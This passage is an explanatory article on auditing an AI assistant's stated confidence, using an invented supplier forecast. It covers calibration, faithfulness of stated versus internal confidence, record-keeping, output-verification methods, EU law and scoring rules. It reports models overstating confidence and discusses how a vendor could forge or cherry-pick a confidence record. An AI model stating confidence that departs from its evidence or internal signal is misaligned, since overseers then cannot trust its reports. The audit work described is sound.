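# Auditing an AI's stated confidence in individual decisions

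## What a stated confidence claims and what an audit of it would check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, often attach a probability to their output. An answer may come with the note "90% sure", or a forecast of a late shipment with a probability of 80%. That probability, or a word such as "likely" used in its place, is the model's stated confidence. People and software act on it. A company may send out every answer above some confidence threshold and have staff check the rest, or spend money based on a forecast if its stated probability is high enough.

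An audit of stated confidence checks, after the fact, whether the number reflected the evidence the model had. Researchers mostly study this over hundreds or thousands of answers. Someone who has lost money on one forecast has a harder problem because they have only a single number to examine.

### The supplier case

The discussion below uses one invented case. A company tells its AI purchasing assistant that a certain supplier misses half its deadlines. The assistant reads three reports, all predicting that the supplier will miss its next deadline. Reports of this kind are right 65% of the time, whether the delivery turns out to be late or on time. The assistant states an 87% probability of a missed deadline and books a standby supplier. The delivery arrives on time. It later emerges that the second and third reports were copies of the first.

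The arithmetic that would give 87% is short. A supplier that misses half its deadlines starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Each report then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the supplier will be late than if it will be on time. Here that is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Three independent reports multiply the odds three times:

(0.65/0.35)³ ≈ 6.41, and 6.41/(1 + 6.41) ≈ 86.5%

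A copy adds no evidence because it would read the same as the original whether or not the supplier was going to be late. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so one report with two copies leaves the odds at 1.86 to 1, a probability of 65%. The assistant's number matches the result of the first calculation, but this does not prove that the assistant did that calculation.

Copies of this kind are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They also showed language models false claims about invented people, backed either by one report or by three identical reprints under different outlets' names. With three reprints instead of one report, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for the small model Llama 3.2 and from 21%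 to 90% for phi4, a somewhat larger model.

Stronger models can do much better, at least when they are told how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on essentially a laboratory version of the supplier case, in which reports are right 65% of the time and the prompt discloses how far reports from one source depend on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted partly dependent reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, counted three pure copies as about 2.9 independent reports. In the supplier case, that weighting would produce a confidence of roughly 86% when the correct figure is 65%.

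### Numbers, categories and hedges

The assistant gave a number, which is the easiest form to audit. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for a multiple-choice answer and a probability from 0 to 100. A model can also pick from a few categories. In one test by Metales and colleagues, the model could answer True, Unsure or False, and extra copies of a report moved answers from Unsure to True. Most everyday output expresses confidence only in hedged prose, such as "it is likely that the supplier will be late."

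Hedges are hard to turn back into numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently with their own confidence. For each phrase, they measured how well the sentences containing it held up when the model answered the same question again. On the same task, a phrase's average score predicted the score for a new sentence to within 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different task, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. An auditor therefore cannot use a model's trivia answers to determine what it means by "likely" in a delivery forecast.

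Numbers have a milder version of the same problem, since the 87% depends partly on how the question was worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held two models' trivia answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The figure moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone. The sample was small, with 99 questions per model.

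### Calibration

The usual test of stated probabilities is calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies over many cases. About 80% of the predictions given a probability of 80% should come true. Suppose three assistants forecast the same 20 deliveries, and the supplier misses 10 of them.

| Assistant | Stated probability of a miss | Forecasts | Misses | Share missed | Brier score over all 20 |
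|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.16 |
| | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | |
| Constant | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.18 |
| | 5% | 10 | 2 | 20% | |

The last column gives the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. When the calibrated assistant says 80% and the supplier is late, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; when the supplier is punctual, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the supplier is late in eight of ten such cases, the average score is 0.16. The 20% forecasts also average 0.16. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real probability.

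The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it states the base rate every time and so gives no information about any particular delivery. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) includes this weakness among its reasons for calling calibration insufficient. The overconfident assistant gets a better Brier score, despite exaggerating, because it distinguishes risky deliveries from safe ones.

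Real models sometimes behave almost like the constant assistant. The supplementary data to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) include the confidence, out of 100, that three models stated when they graded student work. The ratings varied little between assignments, averaging 60.1 for Claude, 87.9 for Gemini and 76.5 for GPT, with standard deviations of 3 to 5.4 points. Higher confidence did not go with smaller errors for any of the models, and for Gemini and GPT it went with slightly larger ones.

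Overconfidence is the more familiar fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents and found that OpenAI's models stated about 98% confidence in their most confident answers, but about 82% of those answers were right. The size of such gaps depends on how strictly the grader marks answers.

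*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing calibration measures need only two inputs per case, a confidence score and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. This makes calibration easy to check, but it is a drawback when auditing a single decision, because the calculation uses neither the three reports nor anything inside the model.

### Faithfulness

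A second standard compares the stated number with the model's internal confidence. This means any estimate of how sure the model is, based on its token probabilities, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or its activations (the numbers computed inside the network as it runs).

A language model writes one token at a time, a word or a piece of one, and before each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token probability is the probability it assigned to a given piece of text, and the logarithm of that is the log-probability. When an assistant writes "87%", it has also assigned a token probability to the characters "87", perhaps 0.4. That 0.4 measures how likely the model was to write "87" rather than, say, "85" or "90", and doesn't directly measure how likely the supplier is to be late. The token probability of "late" as against "on time" in the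 forecast would be a better guide. Log-probabilities can be quite good guides. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found that they had a small calibration error and separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as a predictor trained for the purpose.

Faithfulness is agreement between the stated and the internal confidence in the same case. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores it, for each step of a model's reasoning, as

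F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the confidence the wording conveys and C the internal confidence. If the assistant's internal confidence in a late delivery were 60%, its stated 87% would score 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The result is only as good as C, which is a proxy and changes with the method of estimating it. (The word itself also shifts between papers. Matta and colleagues use "faithfulness" for stability under rewording, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses it for a match with the actual outcome.)

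When D and C differ, the model may still have a useful internal signal of its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models often have such a signal but their stated confidence fails to express it, and reports that adjusting the output to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. But internal confidence can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each question from the model DeepSeek Flash, and in four of its nine errors, all three repeated the original mistake. In those four cases, a stated confidence that faithfully reflected the agreement would have been high even though the answer was false.

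### Support by the evidence

The supported probability is the one that the evidence available to the model at the time justifies, whatever happened afterwards. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, treats the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence as the degree to which the evidence supports it, regardless of what anyone believes. Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, argues that a theory of probabilistic reasoning needs both degrees of belief, for making decisions, and degrees of support, for weighing hypotheses. An audit of faithfulness looks for something like a degree of belief inside the model, while an audit of support examines the reports instead.

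An audit needs to define what counts as available evidence. In *AlphaBet*, a method for training forecasting agents, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two shortfalls. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast from everything published by the forecast date and the best forecast from what the agent retrieved. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the number the agent states. If a search would have exposed the copied reports but the assistant never ran it, the assistant failed at research, and the material it did have may have supported more than 65%. If the three reports carried the same byline and the same paragraphs, the assistant already had evidence of the copying, and stating 87% was a reporting failure.

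Here, the supported probability is the best forecast from the information the assistant had. It is 86.5% if that information established that the reports were independent, 65% if it showed the copying, and somewhere in between if it didn't settle the question. Real evidence seldom comes with a reliability of exactly 65%, and Climenhaga allows that degrees of support may be imprecise or have no unique value, so an auditor should often expect a range.

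The model's own explanation may not help an auditor much. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compares reports by three research agents on one forecasting question. All three gathered relevant evidence and discussed it sensibly, then gave a specific probability without showing how they got it from their prose conclusions.

### Meeting one standard and failing the others

The supplier case doesn't specify the assistant's track record or internal confidence, so each row below describes a different possible assistant. In every row, we assume the copying was obvious from the material, which makes the supported probability 65%.

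| Stated confidence | How often its forecasts at that number came true | Internal confidence | Supported probability | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 87% | 60% | 65% | Calibration |
| 87% | 70% | 87% | 65% | Faithfulness |
| 65% | 80% | 87% | 65% | Support |

The calibrated assistant's forecasts come true at the stated rate because its errors cancel. If 35 of every 100 forecasts at 87% rest on evidence that supports 65%, and the other 65 on evidence that supports 99%, about 87 of the 100 come true. The supplier forecast is one of the 35. The faithful assistant counts copies as confirmations and accurately reports the inflated confidence that results. The last assistant makes the same mistake internally, but an instruction to tone down high numbers happens to lower this forecast to 65%, the figure the evidence supports.

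### Whether the answer was right

None of the three standards depends on whether the supplier was late. The delivery was on time, so the forecast favored the wrong outcome. But a supported probability of 65% leaves a 35% chance of an on-time delivery, and even 86.5% leaves about one chance in seven. If the truck had been late, the 87% would have seemed right, even though two of the reports were copies. The calibrated assistant in the table of 20 deliveries favored the wrong outcome four times. If it had never done so, its stated confidence of 80% would have been too low.

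Accuracy and the quality of stated confidence can also differ over many cases. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. The volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly but scored almost the same, 0.105, by better judging which answers were doubtful. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

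Whether the company should have booked the standby is a separate question, which depends on the costs of a standby and a late delivery. If a standby was cheap enough, the company should have booked one at 65% too.

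## Preserving and verifying the record of the decision

To find out where the 87% came from, an auditor needs to see what the assistant read and what it wrote. Much of that is lost when the assistant finishes unless someone saves it. The company can't tell in advance which forecast it will dispute, so it has to save the same items for every forecast. This also gives the auditor undisputed forecasts to compare with the disputed one.

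### What to save

| Item | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | Rerunning the decision; finding instructions that could have raised or lowered the number |
| Retrieved documents and tool results, exactly as the model received them | Working out the supported probability; rerunning the decision with altered evidence |
| Model version, software and hardware | Rerunning the decision on the same system; finding other forecasts by the same model |
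| Sampling settings and random seed | Checking whether the model would have chosen the recorded words |
| Token probabilities, including those of the runners-up | Comparing the stated number with the model's internal confidence |
| Exact request for a confidence | Measuring how far the wording moved the number |
| Full output, and the number the user saw | Finding any rounding or adjustment between the model and the user |
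| Timestamp | Separating what the model could have known from what came out later |

In *EigenAI*, Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for making AI output repeatable, which fixes many of these items before the model runs. Each request specifies the model, the software package, the type of graphics processor (GPU), the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and the random seed. The raw scores behind the token probabilities are optional, but they are worth saving for an audit of confidence because nobody can recompute them without the original model.

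It also matters who picks the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In EigenAI, the customer sets it in a signed request. If the vendor picked it, the vendor could try different seeds until the assistant produced a convenient confidence figure, and the record of that last run would still be genuine.

### Cryptographic commitments

An auditor can't rely on a log that the vendor could have edited after the dispute began. A cryptographic commitment makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make two files with the same hash. When the assistant makes its forecast, the vendor hashes the record and sends the hash to the company. Months later, the vendor hands over the record and the auditor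 hashes it again. If the two hashes match, the record hasn't changed since the vendor first hashed it.

A commitment to the stated confidence alone is easy to reverse, because anyone could hash all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the number before hashing it.

Ribeiro Alves and colleagues use a Merkle tree for retrieved documents and tool results. The system hashes each document, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. The vendor commits to the root and can later reveal the second supplier report, plus the few hashes that connect it to the root, while keeping everything else private.

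A commitment shows that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the assistant reported its confidence honestly or that the record is the only one. A vendor could commit to two forecasts for the same delivery, one at 87% and one at 20%, and later produce whichever looked better. To prevent that, the company should receive exactly one numbered commitment with each forecast and keep its own log of when each one arrives.

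### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

If an auditor checks a record by running the saved prompt again, the assistant might state a different confidence from the one recorded, even if nobody has tampered with the record.

A model can give different outputs for the same input for two reasons. The first is that models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability. Saving the random seed makes those picks repeatable, at least in principle. The second is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds the 0.8 to 100, it gets 101.

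A language model does billions of such additions, and their order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. The runs produced 80 different outputs.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes, and that can change everything after it. If "87" and "85" were almost equally likely, a rerun that gives 85% instead of the recorded 87% is not evidence of tampering.

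### Verification that tolerates small differences

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, is a way of checking a recorded output without expecting an exact match. Its main version works as follows:

1. The verifier takes a trusted copy of the model and feeds it the saved prompt and the saved output together. This yields the model's score for every possible token at every position. It is faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the positions at once.
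2. The verifier uses the saved seed to recreate the random noise that decided the lottery. The final score of token *i* is zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score, gᵢ the noise and T the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The token with the highest final score should be the one in the record.
3. If the record has a different token, the verifier subtracts that token's final score from the highest one. The gap is zero when the tokens agree.
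4. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with results from systems known to be running correctly.

Suppose the verifier's final scores are 12.41 for "85" and 12.40 for "87", but the record says 87%. Rounding could easily explain the mismatch, since the scores differ by only 0.01. If the scores were 12.4 for "65" and 6.2 for "87", rounding would be a poor explanation, and the auditor should ask whether someone changed the number.

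In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when nothing was wrong. The method also detected 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) much less precisely to save computing resources. With 300 tokens of output, it separated quantized from correct runs almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Subtler changes, such as storing only the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the trusted results came from a mix of hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model.

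Someone auditing a single decision has few tokens to check. The figure "87" takes up only a token or two. A 400-token explanation alongside it might be enough to expose heavy quantization, but a smaller change would show up only across many decisions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the method verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer in it.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. While the model runs, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of its activations, which the verifier later compares with its own. This method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The fingerprints took less than one byte per token in the easier tests and up to 30 bytes in the hardest one. However, they only show that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words. A provider could write "87%" by hand, run the model over it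 and save valid fingerprints.

The main version costs the provider nothing extra, and checking is cheap because running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens. Both versions require the model's weights, so outsiders can check open models, but for a closed model the company would have to rely on the provider to run the check or give an auditor access.

### Deterministic inference

Another approach is to remove the variation, so that a rerun has to match exactly. Some widely used software for running models has a mode intended to do this. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, each in two configurations. The tests changed things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as which other requests the server handled at the same time, and checked whether the model's scores stayed identical to the last bit. With the model Llama 3.1 8B,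 three of the four configurations passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, none did, and each configuration matched in between 209 and 447 comparisons.

Some of the worst mismatches came from comparing scores computed while the model was writing with scores computed by feeding it the finished text. An auditor who recomputes token probabilities from a saved answer is making this comparison. The mismatches don't necessarily change which token the model picks, but they mean an auditor can't treat every discrepancy as tampering.

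Qin and colleagues built a program called Vosti to avoid these mismatches. They call a system deterministic if, with the model and setup unchanged, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always give bit-identical scores at every position. Vosti achieves this mainly by fixing the order of the arithmetic in advance, where other programs adjust it to the current workload, and by reusing stored intermediate results only when the preceding text is exactly the same. Its developers proved that these rules make the output repeatable, under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. In testing, all 5,488 comparisons across seven models matched.

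In simulated agent sessions, Vosti was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. It finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but was slower than SGLang's. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

Deterministic inference makes a record simple to check. EigenAI reruns the request and compares the outputs byte by byte, so one honest rerun is enough to expose a false record. But the rerun needs the same GPU type, driver and software, and someone has to keep that setup available for as long as a dispute might arise. A matching rerun also doesn't show that the output was good. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. Similarly, an assistant that counts copied reports as independent will repeat that error on every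 rerun.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A vendor can use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced an output, so the auditor doesn't have to rerun the model. Full proofs are extremely slow to produce because they cover every step of the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, would take about 18 days, on top of 23 days of preparation.

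Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save time by checking only a random sample of the steps:

1. The vendor commits to the model's weights in advance. When the model runs, the vendor also commits to its activations, using a Merkle tree.
2. The auditor picks one value in the output at random. The vendor reveals it, along with the activations and weights that went into it.
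3. The auditor recalculates the value as a_j = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where the aᵢ are the activations that fed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function.
4. The auditor picks one of those activations at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back through the network to the prompt.

Following a path back to the prompt works better than checking scattered points, because two models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A check of those layers would usually pass even if the vendor had used the wrong model.

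On Llama 2 7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, while the full-proof system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. To answer an auditor's questions months later, the vendor would also have to keep the activations, about 50 million numbers in this test, or be able to recompute them exactly.

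The method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof. It is designed to catch a vendor that used a substantially different model, and it could miss a small error. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations that would pass. One attack swapped tokens in the output and then searched for matching activations, which is roughly what a vendor would do to change a stated confidence of 65% to 87%. None of the attacks worked, but a better one might. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, so vendors of closed models may refuse to take part.

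### When a rerun is impossible or misleading

All these methods assume that the model still exists. If the vendor has retired it, an auditor can still read the reports and any saved token probabilities, but can't test how the assistant would have responded to other inputs. Testing its successor isn't a substitute, because the successor may respond differently.

Even when a model of the same name is available, it may behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A similar bug could replace the most likely confidence figure with the second most likely. They also cite tests of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of tool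 use. The model's name is therefore not enough for the record. It is better to record a hash of the weights and the exact software version, because a software fault can change the output while the weights stay the same.

In the supplier case, losing the documents harms the audit more than losing the model. If the log contains only links to the three reports, and the websites have since edited or deleted them, the auditor can no longer check whether the reports shared a byline or whole paragraphs when the assistant read them. The probability supported by the evidence depends on whether they did, and rerunning the assistant cannot recover the missing text.

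A rerun can also use information that the assistant didn't originally have. If the assistant searches the live web, it may find that the delivery arrived on time, or that two of the reports were copies. It might then state a much lower probability, which would make the original 87% look careless. A newer model may have learned the same facts in training. The auditor should turn off live search, give the original model the saved documents and set its clock to the original date.

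### What the law requires

Four articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to such records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) and Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain the main elements of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the system's role in it. This applies if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

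None of the four requires anyone to log a stated confidence. For most systems, Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor performance, but doesn't list those events. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but need not include how confident the system was.

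The three articles on logging don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

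Article 86 is in a different chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows no postponement for that chapter. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, also describes the delay as limited to the chapter on high-risk systems.

It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption covers systems already in use and frees their deployers from Article 86 as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their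 design does not change.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, which could help an investigation. This power covers AI systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it doesn't help if the company never saved them.

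The supplier forecast would probably fall outside the logging and explanation rules even after 2027, because choosing when to book a standby supplier isn't one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. If the company wants the records, it should require them in its contract with the vendor before the assistant makes its first forecast.

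## What the outcome of one decision can show

Once the record is secure, the auditor can score the forecast. The assistant had put the probability of a delay at 87%, but the delivery arrived on time, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.87² ≈ 0.76. Lower is better, and a forecast of 65% would have scored 0.42. The derivation shows why the worse score doesn't prove that the 87% figure was dishonest or careless, even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts.

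### Why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts

Let p be the real probability of a late delivery and q the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability p the delivery is late and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is on time and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, because it doesn't contain q. The term (q − p)² is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the honest report has the lowest expected score.

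Some rules that look just as sensible lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half. A forecaster who thought a delay 65% likely would do best by reporting 100%.

The table applies the Brier score to three possible reports when the real probability of a delay is 65%.

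| Reported probability of a delay | Score if late | Score if on time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 87% | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The honest report has the best average score, but a report of 87% scores better whenever the delivery is late, which happens 65 times in 100. When the delivery is on time, the forecaster who ruled out a delay scores best, although that policy is by far the worst of the three on average. Properness guarantees that the honest report has the best average score, which is in the last column, but an auditor with one delivery sees only one of the two columns before it.

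The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, and the curve bends upwards, so that point is the minimum. The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. The Brier score is 0.98 when a 99% forecast fails and 1 when a 100% forecast fails, while the logarithmic scores are 4.6 and infinity.

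The logarithmic score for the on-time delivery is 2.04 for the 87% forecast and 1.05 for a 65% forecast. The difference, 0.99, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the delivery counts against 87% relative to 65%.

### The delivery as evidence

An on-time delivery had a probability of 13% if the right probability of a delay was 87%, and 35% if it was 65%. The on-time delivery therefore favors 65% by 0.35/0.13, or about 2.7 to 1. An auditor who began with even odds between the two figures should now give the lower one a probability of about 73%.

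Other rivals can do better than 65%, but only up to a limit. The most successful rival would have been certain of an on-time delivery, and it gains 1/0.13, or about 7.7 to 1. The limit depends only on the stated confidence:

| Stated probability of a delay | Ratio favoring 65% after an on-time delivery | Largest ratio for any rival |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 7 | 20 |
| 99% | 35 | 100 |
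| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

A failed 99% forecast is strong evidence that something was wrong, but a system that makes 10,000 well-supported forecasts at 99% should have about 100 such failures. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave that outcome no chance, as a failed 100% forecast did. Even then, the auditor should check the record for the unrounded figure, since a program that shows whole percentages would display 99.6% as 100%.

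A late delivery would have been even weaker evidence. It would have favored 87% over 65% by 1.3 to 1, and it could not have favored any other probability over 87% by more than 1.15 to 1.

The weight an auditor should give the 2.7 to 1 ratio also depends on what else the auditor knows. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) argue that an outcome has no direct bearing on the quality of a decision but can matter indirectly in two ways. It can give some indication of what the decision-maker knew and the judge doesn't, and it can improve estimates for similar cases in future. They illustrate the second with a deck of cards. Drawing a card gives some information about the proportions in an unknown deck, but none if the deck is already known to be ordinary.

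The supplier case is like the ordinary deck if the documents survive. The auditor already knows how reliable the reports and the supplier are and can check for shared bylines, so the delivery doesn't change the supported probability. If the reports are lost, the auditor has to rely on weaker evidence, including the outcome.

### Betting against the forecast

Statisticians can turn such ratios into a formal test, which is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the assistant had to sell tickets at prices that match its forecast. A ticket that pays $1 if the delivery is late costs 87 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is on time costs 13 cents. An auditor who thinks the chance of a late delivery is 65% spends 65 cents of a dollar on "late" tickets and 35 cents on "on time" tickets. A late delivery would leave the auditor with 0.65/0.87, or about $0.75. The on-time delivery pays 0.35/0.13, or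 about $2.69, which is the likelihood ratio again.

If 87% is right, the average payout is 0.87 × 0.75 + 0.13 × 2.69, which is $1 before rounding. The auditor can't expect to make money against a correct forecast, so a large profit is evidence that the forecast was wrong. The payout is an e-value, which Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) define in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20.

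By this measure, $2.69 is very little. A single failure can yield 20 to 1 only if the forecast gave success at least a 95% chance. At exactly 95%, the auditor would have to stake everything on failure.

The auditor must choose the bet without using the outcome. Someone who waits for the delivery and then picks the best rival figure will always seem to win: $7.69 after an on-time delivery and $1.15 after a late one. If 87% is right, these payoffs average $2 per dollar staked, so the result is no longer an e-value. The rival figure of 65% avoids this problem because it comes from the copied reports.

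#### Evidence from a series of forecasts

The test becomes useful when the auditor can repeat it. The auditor stakes the whole payout from one delivery on the next, so the ratios multiply. Three on-time deliveries in a row, each after a forecast of 87%, would turn $1 into about $19.50.

If the forecasts are right, the chance that the auditor's money ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 5%, however many deliveries there are. The auditor may therefore check after each one and stop at any time. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point would be invalid, because the data determined when she stopped. If she waits for the full year, an opposite bias in the second half may hide the first.

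The number of cases needed depends on how fast the money grows. If the real rate of delays is 65%, the logarithm of the auditor's money grows on average by

0.65 ln(0.65/0.87) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.13) ≈ 0.157

per delivery. Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3.00, and 3.00/0.157 is about 19. An auditor should therefore expect to need about 19 comparable cases, and choosing which cases are comparable is a difficult problem in itself. Luck still matters a lot at this size. Nineteen deliveries with 12 delays and 7 on-time arrivals give 31 to 1, while 13 delays and 6 on-time arrivals give less than 9 to 1. Smaller errors take far longer to detect. If the real rate were 80%, the auditor would need about 157 cases to reach 20 to 1 against 87%.

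The idea predates its name, since Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945 also multiplies likelihood ratios, though it stops as soon as the product crosses a boundary fixed in advance. The main modern papers that Arnold and colleagues cite are Grünwald and colleagues (2019), Vovk and Wang (2021), and Shafer (2021), who calls the payout a betting score. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) and Choe and Ramdas (2021) first used e-values to compare two forecasters who give probabilities for yes-or-no events, the setting closest to a delivery forecast. Arnold and colleagues test calibration alone, mainly for forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

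Simple multiplication requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, which is harder to ensure when forecasts overlap. If the assistant forecasts five deliveries ahead, four earlier forecasts are still unresolved each time it makes a new one. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) combines the evidence differently in such cases and raises the threshold, from the usual 20 to about 87 for forecasts five steps ahead.

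### Hindsight bias

Knowing that the delivery was on time can distort an auditor's judgment of what the three reports supported beforehand. The classic experiments on this effect are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, but this was false for three of those four groups.

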